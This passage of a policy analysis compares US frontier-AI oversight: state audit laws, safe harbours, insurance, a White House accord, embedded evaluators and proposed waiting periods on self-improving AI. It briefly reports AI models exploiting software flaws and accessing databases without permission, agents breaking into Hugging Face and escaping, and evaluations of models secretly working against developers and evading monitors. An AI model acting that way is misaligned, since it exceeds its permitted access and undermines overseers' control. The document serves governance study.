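| Main dates | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Criteria for verifiers by January 2028, register of auditors by January 2029 |
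| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
| Who checks | Attorney general | Attorney general | Yearly auditor and attorney general | State agency, which checks the auditors |
| What an auditor may see | No auditor | No auditor | All materials reasonably necessary | No right of access |
| What the public sees | Framework and model reports | Framework and model reports | The same, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | Details of each auditor, but not its audits |
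| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Carahsoft, a technology supplier, puts the Illinois maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Meta, with revenue of $200 billion a year, takes in $3 million about every eight minutes. The EU could fine Meta up to 2,000 times that amount.

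Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares SB 53 with SB 1047, an earlier and much harsher bill that the governor vetoed. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. If that cost was $500 million, the developer could have owed up to $50 million and then $150 million. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, so a developer that broke several promises could owe several million.

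### California's first year without audits

SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own published framework, but it doesn't require anyone to check compliance regularly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required a yearly audit, with the results sent to the attorney general, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Legislators removed the audit requirement before passing the bill.

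OpenAI's dispute with a watchdog over safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex arose in the second month of California's SB 53. Under the law, whether the company broke its framework is also a legal question, but no auditor was responsible for answering it. California does not appear to have penalised any developer under SB 53 by early December 2026, which could mean that developers are complying or that nobody can tell when they aren't.

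*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, is mainly guidance on how to carry out SB 53, so it doesn't settle the matter. Ten months after the law took effect, the report treats several basic choices as still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports.

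Ziosi recounts that AI models exploited previously unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission. She and her colleagues want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Both recommendations suggest that the state cannot yet do much of the verifying that the report's title refers to. Some of the contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in these recommendations. One writer now works for Anthropic, another works for the California office that receives incident reports, and Dean Ball, an adviser, has moved to OpenAI.

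### What an Illinois auditor will check

California and New York both considered mandatory audits before Illinois adopted them. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement in the RAISE Act, but negotiators removed it after months of heavy influence from industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. Industry groups also opposed the Illinois bill, arguing that there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards, but OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

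The Illinois auditor must have experience in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. It can see whatever it reasonably needs. Its report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe what they examined. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report and send them to the state, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

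The Illinois law would take one important judgement away from the company. xAI, for example, decided for itself that its limit on lying didn't apply to a coding model. Under the law, an auditor would have to decide in writing whether releasing that model was a material deviation. The decision would probably come months after the release, which the auditor could not have stopped.

The auditor also measures the developer against a framework that the developer wrote, so a company that promises less will find it easier to pass. By contrast, a federal discussion draft from June 2026 would have verifiers assess twice a year whether the framework is adequate.

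Illinois gives employees a larger role in checking compliance than the other two states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and summarise the reports for directors every quarter. New York's law does not protect whistleblowers. An employee may notice a broken commitment the week it happens, so this channel could reveal it sooner than the audit.

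### Dean Ball's exchange of oversight for legal protection

Audits are easier to introduce if developers want them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a safe harbour, which is legal protection for companies that meet a stated condition. A government would authorise several private bodies to set safety standards and check developers against them. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would confirm that the developer met a "heightened standard of care". In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that covers most claims for injury and damage.

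If a criminal used a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. The developer could still face claims under other laws, such as civil rights and consumer protection laws. The protection covers only misuse by customers, so the developer would presumably also remain liable for harm the model caused when nobody was misusing it.

Ball doubts that a conventional regulator could keep up with AI. He points out that rules for models above a certain size missed the first reasoning models, even though these were among the most advanced. He therefore wants oversight to cover the whole company, including its internal models and research practices. Private bodies could try different methods and compete on cost and technical standards. They could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.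 In the 1970s, a legal settlement stopped American carmakers from sharing their research on emission controls.

A safe harbour would cost the government almost nothing, unlike a prize or a tax credit. The people who could no longer sue would bear the losses instead.

### What California dropped from SB 813

The first version of SB 813, from March 2025, went further than Ball's proposal. It would have given an AI developer a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage if a private body had certified its model, whether or not a customer had misused the model. The only exception was intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) that immunity discourages care and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause.

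The committee also found weak controls on the certifiers. The bill required the attorney general to judge whether each certifier was independent of the AI industry, but it set no threshold for independence and left each certifier to audit its own. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, told the committee that it was one of a handful of bodies qualified to become a certifier. Both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the bill.

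Legislators weakened the protection in stages, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The next version required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. An injured person usually has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption protected developers much less than a complete defence. A later version removed the presumption.

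Under the signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit over harm from AI. This is not a safe harbour, because a court may take the audit into account and still find the developer liable. A developer could probably have offered a good audit as evidence of care without the law. An injured person could also use a bad audit to show that the developer knew about a problem.

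It is also unclear which audits qualify. An earlier draft would have created a commission to write safety standards, including advanced ones that went beyond legal requirements. Business groups objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about every use of AI, and the final law has no commission. The state's Government Operations Agency must identify existing standards while it develops criteria for approving verifiers, but it doesn't have to write new ones. Legislators also narrowed an earlier draft's definition of an audit, from a check of whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability and security to a check of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law.

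### What California requires of auditors

Only a system for approving auditors remains. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to use one. Those that do can pay the auditor at market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result.

AB 1405 covers a wider group. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of AI controls required by state law must first join a public register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor may not review its own work or assign anyone who had a major role in the audited work at the developer in the previous 12 months. Its report must describe any evidence or access it lacked, which would help readers tell a clean result from a shallow check. However, the auditor gives the report only to the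 company it audited.

The final law bans auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company only while they are auditing it. An auditor who hopes to join a frontier developer can therefore give it a favorable report and apply as soon as the audit is finished. An earlier draft would have banned auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. It would also have started registration in January 2027, two years earlier than the final law does.

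Licensed accountants are exempt from several of these rules if they follow their own profession's rules. The exemption could bring large accounting firms into the market quickly, though they may know more about internal controls than about AI models.

### Why competing verifiers may be lenient

Ball's exchange could improve safety, but only if developers can't choose a lenient verifier. Suppose a developer expects to lose $100 million a year in lawsuits over customers' misuse of its model. A strict verifier requires safeguards that would halve both the misuse and the losses, while a lenient one requires only $10 million of paperwork. Either verifier's certificate protects the developer from all the lawsuits. The table shows the developer's total yearly cost in millions of dollars.

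| Developer's choice | If safeguards cost 80 | If safeguards cost 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate and no safeguards | 100 | 100 |
| Safeguards without a certificate | 130 | 90 |
| Safeguards and a strict certificate | 80 | 40 |
| Lenient certificate without safeguards | 10 | 10 |

If the safeguards cost $80 million, the threat of lawsuits isn't enough to make the developer adopt them, because the developer would be spending $80 million to save $50 million. With a strict certificate, it would adopt them, because the same $80 million would save it $100 million. This is the best case for a safe harbour. But if a lenient verifier is available, the developer chooses that verifier and adopts no safeguards.

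The result is worse if the safeguards cost $40 million, because the developer would have adopted them even without a safe harbour. A lenient certificate gives it a reason to drop them, and misuse doubles.

The safe harbour is also a weak incentive where lawsuits rarely succeed. If victims usually cannot prove which developer's model harmed them, a developer might expect to lose only $20 million a year to lawsuits, and it would not spend $40 million on safeguards to avoid that loss. Legal protection is therefore a strong incentive mainly where the law already gives developers a reason to be careful.

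Ball recognises the danger of a "race to the bottom" and relies partly on the government to prevent it by authorising and overseeing the verifiers. The first version of SB 813 shows what such oversight might involve. A certifier's approval lasted three years, and the attorney general could revoke it if the certifier lost its independence, ignored its own plan or certified a model that caused significant harm. Those powers would give a certifier some reason to be strict, but the attorney general could act on the last ground only after the harm had occurred.

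He can also answer the complaint that legal protection weakens incentives. His verifiers would enforce a higher standard than ordinary care, and developers would have to meet it before anyone was hurt, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards. He doesn't promise complete control of AI, and he compares his plan with the status quo, which has very few rules written for AI. This is a reasonable defence if the standard is higher. In the example, the outcome depends on whether the government closes the lenient verifier. To recognise a lenient verifier reliably, the government would already need to know a good deal about how to judge a developer.

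California avoided most of this risk by removing the protection, but that also removed most of the reward. A developer that volunteers for an audit there may gain some credibility with customers, as supporters of SB 813 hoped, but it gets no clear advantage in court.

### How an insurer differs from a verifier

An insurer also has reason to inspect a developer, because it can lose money if it approves a careless one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when this incentive leads insurance to reduce harm. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for a company that insures AI, but he reports that the company did not pay for the research.

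Insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company that won't pay for the damage has less reason to prevent it. An insurer can counteract this by charging careless customers more, leaving them to pay part of each loss, monitoring them, and refusing claims if they broke the agreed rules. Insurers sometimes fund safety research too. Trout says insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh the carelessness it encourages. In some industries, insurers have instead underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information.

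He expects the greatest benefit for catastrophes that mainly hurt people other than a company's customers. Market pressure does little to prevent these, and managers tend to underestimate them. Frontier AI seems to fit, since its developers are racing for customers and, in Trout's view, many of their founders are overconfident. An insurance bill could turn a remote danger into a cost that developers notice every year.

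Suppose a policy covers $10 billion of catastrophic harm and the insurer estimates a 1 in 200 chance of a full claim each year. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, the premium would be $50 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the developer $25 million a year, so the developer would lose about $2 million for each month it waited to put the safeguard in place. With a constant tax credit, the developer would not lose the reward by waiting.

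An insurer would have difficulty knowing that the chance is 1 in 200. Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but a catastrophe caused by AI would be rare, very large and unlike earlier accidents. AI models also change before anyone can collect much evidence about them. If the insurer can't tell whether a safeguard halves the risk, it has no reason to lower the premium. To find out, it would need much the same access and tests as an auditor.

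Trout doesn't expect a suitable market to develop by itself, partly because ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophes. He would require frontier developers to insure against catastrophic harm but not routine claims. Ideally, a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, would cover them all. Each developer would then have a reason to monitor the others, because it would help pay for their accidents. He would bar a developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owns, since the loss would stay within the business.

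Trout's plan differs from Ball's on two central points. Ball wants several private bodies to compete, while Trout prefers one insurer, which would have no rival to undercut its standards. Ball would reward developers with reduced liability, whereas Trout thinks insurance works best with stronger liability, where victims would not have to prove carelessness and the law would make clear who must pay. Trout's plan guards better against lenient checking, but a mutual owned by a few developers might be lenient with all of them, and a mandate would be much harder to pass than a voluntary scheme.

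### Eighteen months until the first audits

Illinois enacted SB 315 around the start of July 2026, about 18 months before the audits begin. Anthropic's prospectus treats a model as new for six months. At that pace, developers could release and replace three generations of models before the first audit. The duty to follow a published framework begins a year before the audits do, so throughout 2027 Illinois will be in roughly the same position as California is now, with developers required to follow their frameworks but not yet subject to audits.

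The yearly schedule will leave gaps even after 2028. If a developer breaks a promise the day after an audit ends, the next auditor may not examine the breach for a year, and the public may wait another month for the report. The model involved will probably have a successor by then. A yearly audit suits slow-changing work, such as controlling which employees can copy a model's weights. To check decisions about particular models, the auditor would need to review them before each release or work inside the company all year.

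MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* presents the delay as time to train auditors and develop methods. Auditors are scarce, and business groups call the existing supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But the committee also describes a June 2026 proposal from Anthropic that would require developers to bring in independent evaluators within six months of a law's passage. The evaluators would examine a developer's models and safeguards, assess the risks themselves and publish a review of its latest risk report. If Illinois had used that timetable, outside checks would have begun around January 2027.

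Six months may be enough for Anthropic, which already commissions outside reviews, but may be too short for a developer that has never had one. Illinois could have started with the companies best able to comply, or required a trial audit in 2027 with no penalty for its findings. The EU similarly gave developers of general-purpose models a year without fines.

California's rules will arrive too late to help much with the first audits. Its criteria for verifiers are due on the day the Illinois requirement begins, and its register opens a year later. If good auditors are still scarce in late 2027, developers can argue that the government has set a deadline without providing the means to meet it, which is the argument that won European companies a postponement. That argument would be weaker in Illinois than it was in Europe, because the auditor's main task is to compare a company's conduct with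 its own document, which is possible without a reliable test for deception or an official standard for safe AI.

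## The White House Accord, embedded evaluators and proposed waiting periods

The first audits in Illinois will not take place until 2028, and no federal law requires any. President Donald Trump has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, he and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name comes from the term he told federal agencies that day to use for AI. Two of the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised to let outside assessors work inside their offices. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would make developers wait before using a new model to build a better one.

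### Four layers of control

The other four signatories were Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Both companies had accepted the Seoul commitments two years earlier.

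The accord's text fits on one page and describes four layers. In the first, a company uses internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. These controls should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other computer systems. In the second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. The third is an assessment by an independent external auditor or evaluator. In the fourth, a committee of independent directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

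According to an article in the National Law Review, banks and manufacturers already use similar layers, and a duty to have effective controls may stay useful for longer than detailed technical rules, which new models could soon make obsolete. The board committee could also alert directors to a risk when managers want to release a model quickly. But the accord doesn't require the committee to take any specific action when an auditor finds a serious problem.

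The wording of the third layer also limits what an auditor can find. According to the text quoted in the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, the auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides what is intended. If a developer set its monitoring system to review 1 percent of its AI agents' actions, an auditor could truthfully report that the system was operating as intended, even if 1 percent was far too little to catch an agent breaking into another company's network.

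The signed text contains no dates or auditors' names. According to the National Law Review, the accord also has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, no duty to publish their reports, no agency to supervise compliance and no penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, but a company could meet that deadline by signing a contract, before the auditor had examined anything.

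### What the Federal Trade Commission could enforce

The accord's defenders see the missing detail as an advantage. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a voluntary commitment can change as quickly as the technology does. Companies can choose specialist auditors without waiting for the government to license any, and the auditors may find a faulty process before it hurts anyone. If something goes wrong, a court could use the audits to distinguish recklessness from an accident.

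Cato also thinks the promises may be enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against companies that deceive the public, so it could bring a case against a company that announces a safeguard and doesn't provide it. This would give the accord some of the force that earlier voluntary commitments lacked. The FTC was already investigating the AI industry when the accord was new.

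However, the FTC would need a promise specific enough to prove that a company broke it. If a company claimed in January to have hired an independent auditor and had not, the case would be simple. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust", because the accord doesn't define the word. Before the December deadline was set, a company that still planned to hire an auditor could not have been late. The commitments would be easier to enforce if the companies added dates and measurable standards, but that would also reduce the flexibility that Cato values.

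Cato finds it unclear whether a good audit would protect a company from government action, or what would happen to a new developer that never signed. It also points out that small companies had no part in writing rules that may one day apply to them. Cato worries that vague commitments give the executive branch too much freedom to choose its targets and punishments, and cites the government's earlier disputes with Anthropic as a warning.

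### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei promised such access to outside teams, which would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He said he was acting in September because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment on 12 September.

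Embedded evaluators could fill gaps that ordinary testing leaves. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the research nonprofit Redwood Research says that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, adds that tests become less accurate as researchers move from single models to systems of several agents. An evaluator inside the company can look at what agents did during real work, months before the public sees the model.

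By early December both companies had begun to let evaluators in.

| Developer | Evaluator | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture | The first evaluator Anthropic named, paid by Anthropic |
| Anthropic | METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | Team of six, with findings published in November |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Team of six for four months, with two public reports |
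| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study of models' internal calculations and monitoring of training |
| OpenAI | METR and Transluce | Agreements signed on 16 November, as with Apollo and Goodfire |

In November, METR reported from its work at Anthropic that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Outsiders could not have learned this by testing a released model.

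Apollo's assignment at OpenAI is unusually precise. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. An auditor can find evidence against each of these claims more easily than against a general promise to keep models safe.

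OpenAI gives each team access according to "what each evaluation needs". Access can include source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and conversations with researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because an employee can look into something that nobody thought relevant when the work began. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the stronger September promise.

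The teams are also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. John Strand, who owns another security company, calls the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both views are reasonable. Six people can investigate a few specific claims well, but if they report no problems, that shouldn't reassure anyone about the parts of the company they had no time to examine.

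Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. But unlike banks, whose supervisors come from a government regulator, Anthropic and OpenAI can choose their evaluators and end their contracts.

### Who pays the evaluators and controls their reports

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, while the nonprofits it has approached for pilot projects would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard if the partnership counts as significant business.

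Evaluators who refused payment from developers would avoid one conflict of interest but would need another source of funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) who would pay for the work and what business model could support it. A nonprofit that depends on donations may be more independent than a paid contractor, but it will struggle to grow as quickly as the companies it examines. A public body could fund larger teams by collecting a levy from developers and distributing the money itself, so that developers could not choose who received it.

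Evaluators also need to be free to publish bad news. Amodei promised in September that they could publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors, so they discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. METR now has agreements with both companies, so any such ban must apply to individuals, not whole organisations.

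Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

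The companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their methods, but a secret training technique may also be the best evidence that a model is unsafe. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI deals with this fairly well. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Readers would at least know that something was missing, though they would still have to trust Apollo's judgement about how much it mattered.

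### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. He feared that OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result. OpenAI disputed his account and said that working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

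The two accounts may partly overlap. An employee who gives an evaluator an internal document could be helping with a safety assessment and breaking a confidentiality policy at the same time. Whether dismissal was fair would then depend on what the document contained and what the policy allowed. Without those details, the case is weak evidence that OpenAI punishes cooperation with evaluators.

Even so, the dispute could make evaluations worse. Evaluators can rarely tell from documents and logs why a team ignored a warning, so they need employees who will talk to them. Under its agreement, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. An employee with a serious concern would therefore have to take some risk without knowing whether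 the concern would ever become public. Developers could reduce that risk by guaranteeing in writing that staff may speak freely to evaluators.

### Anthropic's proposals for a federal law

Anthropic's June 2026 framework for federal regulation would set a six-month deadline for bringing in independent evaluators. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that these companies would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. A government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk or order its withdrawal.

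On 30 November Amodei published what he called "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The outline's five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and matching the pace of development to progress on safety.

The outline covers what developers do before release. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that a developer would have to assess the risks when it starts training a new frontier model and again when it starts using the model internally. A model that reached a given capability level would have to meet a matching standard of safety and security. The government, or third parties it authorised, would test models and audit developers, and an agency could stop training and internal use as well as public release. These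 powers would cover internal incidents such as the agents' escapes that summer.

Amodei also rejects two concessions that developers might have asked for in return. He wants federal law to set a minimum that most state laws can exceed, so the Illinois audits could continue. He also writes that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Dean Ball's proposal would instead reward developers with legal protection for accepting oversight.

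Mowshowitz agrees with both positions but doubts that risk assessments and audits would have much force. He argues that a determined company could satisfy almost any reporting rule without revealing much. His example is Anthropic, which wrote one safety document to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate one as its own policy. An embedded evaluator could compare the two documents with what the company does, but only if the law guaranteed access. He says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet given the full access it promised.

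Amodei also relies on a reward that needs no law, an advantage in recruiting. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to mention that practice to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in it. This is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for researchers. The reward would work best for practices that recruits care about and can see from outside, and it gives a company no reason to fix weaknesses that only its own staff know about.

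### How a waiting period would work

The speed limit is the newest part of the outline. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. Amodei says current models can't yet do this without people but may be able to in the near future. Under his proposal, a developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a new and much more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of later models. People could study the new model during that time, and a government agency could extend the wait.

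Anthropic is trying a shorter waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work once it has checked that internal use is safe.

The effect of a wait depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose a developer needs 180 days of research to build its next model if it keeps using its current one, and that a new model does the same research *s* times as fast. If the developer must wait *w* days before using the new model, the research takes

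*w* + (180 − *w*)/*s* days.

The table uses this formula for three levels of help.

| Research time with the new model from the first day | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 days | 152 days | 160 days | 165 days |
| 90 days | 97 days | 120 days | 135 days |
| 10 days | 23 days | 67 days | 95 days |

A 90-day wait delays a new model's successor by just 15 days if the new model is only slightly better at research, because the developer keeps working with the old model in the meantime. The same wait adds 85 days if the new model could do the research in ten days. The rule would delay developers little at first and most when AI was doing nearly all the work. Few other deadlines proposed for AI adjust to the danger in this way. METR's finding at Anthropic suggests the delay would currently be modest. METR measured the help Anthropic gets from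 AI as a whole, and any single new model presumably adds only part of that.

A waiting period would be hard to enforce. A developer could make several improvements, each too small to trigger the waiting period, or keep training a model and claim that it was not finished. The exemption for safety work would also be hard to apply because the same experiment can improve both safety and capability, a problem tax officials would also face with a research credit. Only someone with access to the company's computing records could check what a new model had been used for, so the waiting period depends on embedded evaluators or a regulator with similar access.

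Ninety days may also be too short for a thorough study. Apollo's first assessment at OpenAI is due to last four months and covers only one kind of risk. The agency's power to extend the wait would therefore be important.

### Anthropic's own delay

Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though smaller-scale research continues. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

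The number of security issues shows that staff were busy, but outsiders cannot tell how much safer the company became without knowing how serious the issues were. The delay also did not stop Anthropic from selling new products. The Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that the company released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November. Anthropic has since paused general releases of new frontier models while it improves its ability to detect misuse.

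Rivals did not stop either. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei wants frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, so that a careful company doesn't fall behind. He acknowledges that some coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he suggested limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety. The 1969 conspiracy case against American carmakers is a reason to keep such exemptions narrow.

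### Deadlines for the reviewer

Under Amodei's proposal, a slow review delays the developer's release, because the agency can extend the wait while it finishes its work. If the reviewer has a deadline, a slow review instead puts the public at risk, because the company can release the model before the government finishes testing it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, criticised a plan that allowed this. Under such a plan, a developer could benefit from handing over documents late or answering questions slowly.

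| Arrangement | Who has to meet the time limit | What happens if the review is unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days | Developer | The agency can extend the wait |
| Plan criticised by the Institute for Security and Technology | Government tester | The company may release the model |
| US drug review | Food and Drug Administration | The drug stays off the market |

Drug regulation offers some evidence on how deadlines affect reviewers. In 1992 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge drug companies fees, which paid for more staff. In return, the agency agreed to aim for decisions within 6 months on the most urgent drugs and within 12 months, later reduced to 10, on others.

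Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They found that approvals had become concentrated in the weeks just before the deadlines. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with drugs it approved at other times. They also had 4.4 times the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

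If 2 percent of the drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, odds 5.5 times as high would mean that about 10 percent of those approved near a deadline were withdrawn. But withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very imprecise. The odds could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8 times as high, which in this example means a withdrawal rate between just under 3 percent and 36 percent.

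FDA staff challenged the data behind the study, which had found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems. The authors reanalysed the data and stood by their conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among these drugs, using a wider set of measures that included safety alerts.

The comparison doesn't prove that hurried reviewers made mistakes. Drugs with complicated evidence may take longer to review and also be riskier, so more of them would reach the deadline. That explanation is incomplete because the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after their deadlines, and the most complicated cases should have been even more common among those. The study also didn't compare the harm from unsafe drugs with the benefit to patients who got good ones sooner.

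Deadlines could put more pressure on AI testers than on drug reviewers. The FDA could miss its date and still keep a drug off the market. Under the plan that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised, a government tester that missed its deadline could no longer hold back the model. AI testers also have less established science to rely on. If Congress wants to protect developers from endless reviews without allowing automatic release when a test is unfinished, it could start the review period only when a developer has supplied everything the tester needs, and require the agency to publish its reasons for any extension.

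### Critics who want a ban or no speed limit

Some critics think Amodei's outline is far too weak. Democratic Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar argues that the country should ban AI too powerful for people to control, and that slowing it down is not enough.

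Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz points out that the first reason applies only to a halt that leaves some countries out, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included every country. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes safe development is possible, the claim that most clearly separates Amodei from those who want a ban.

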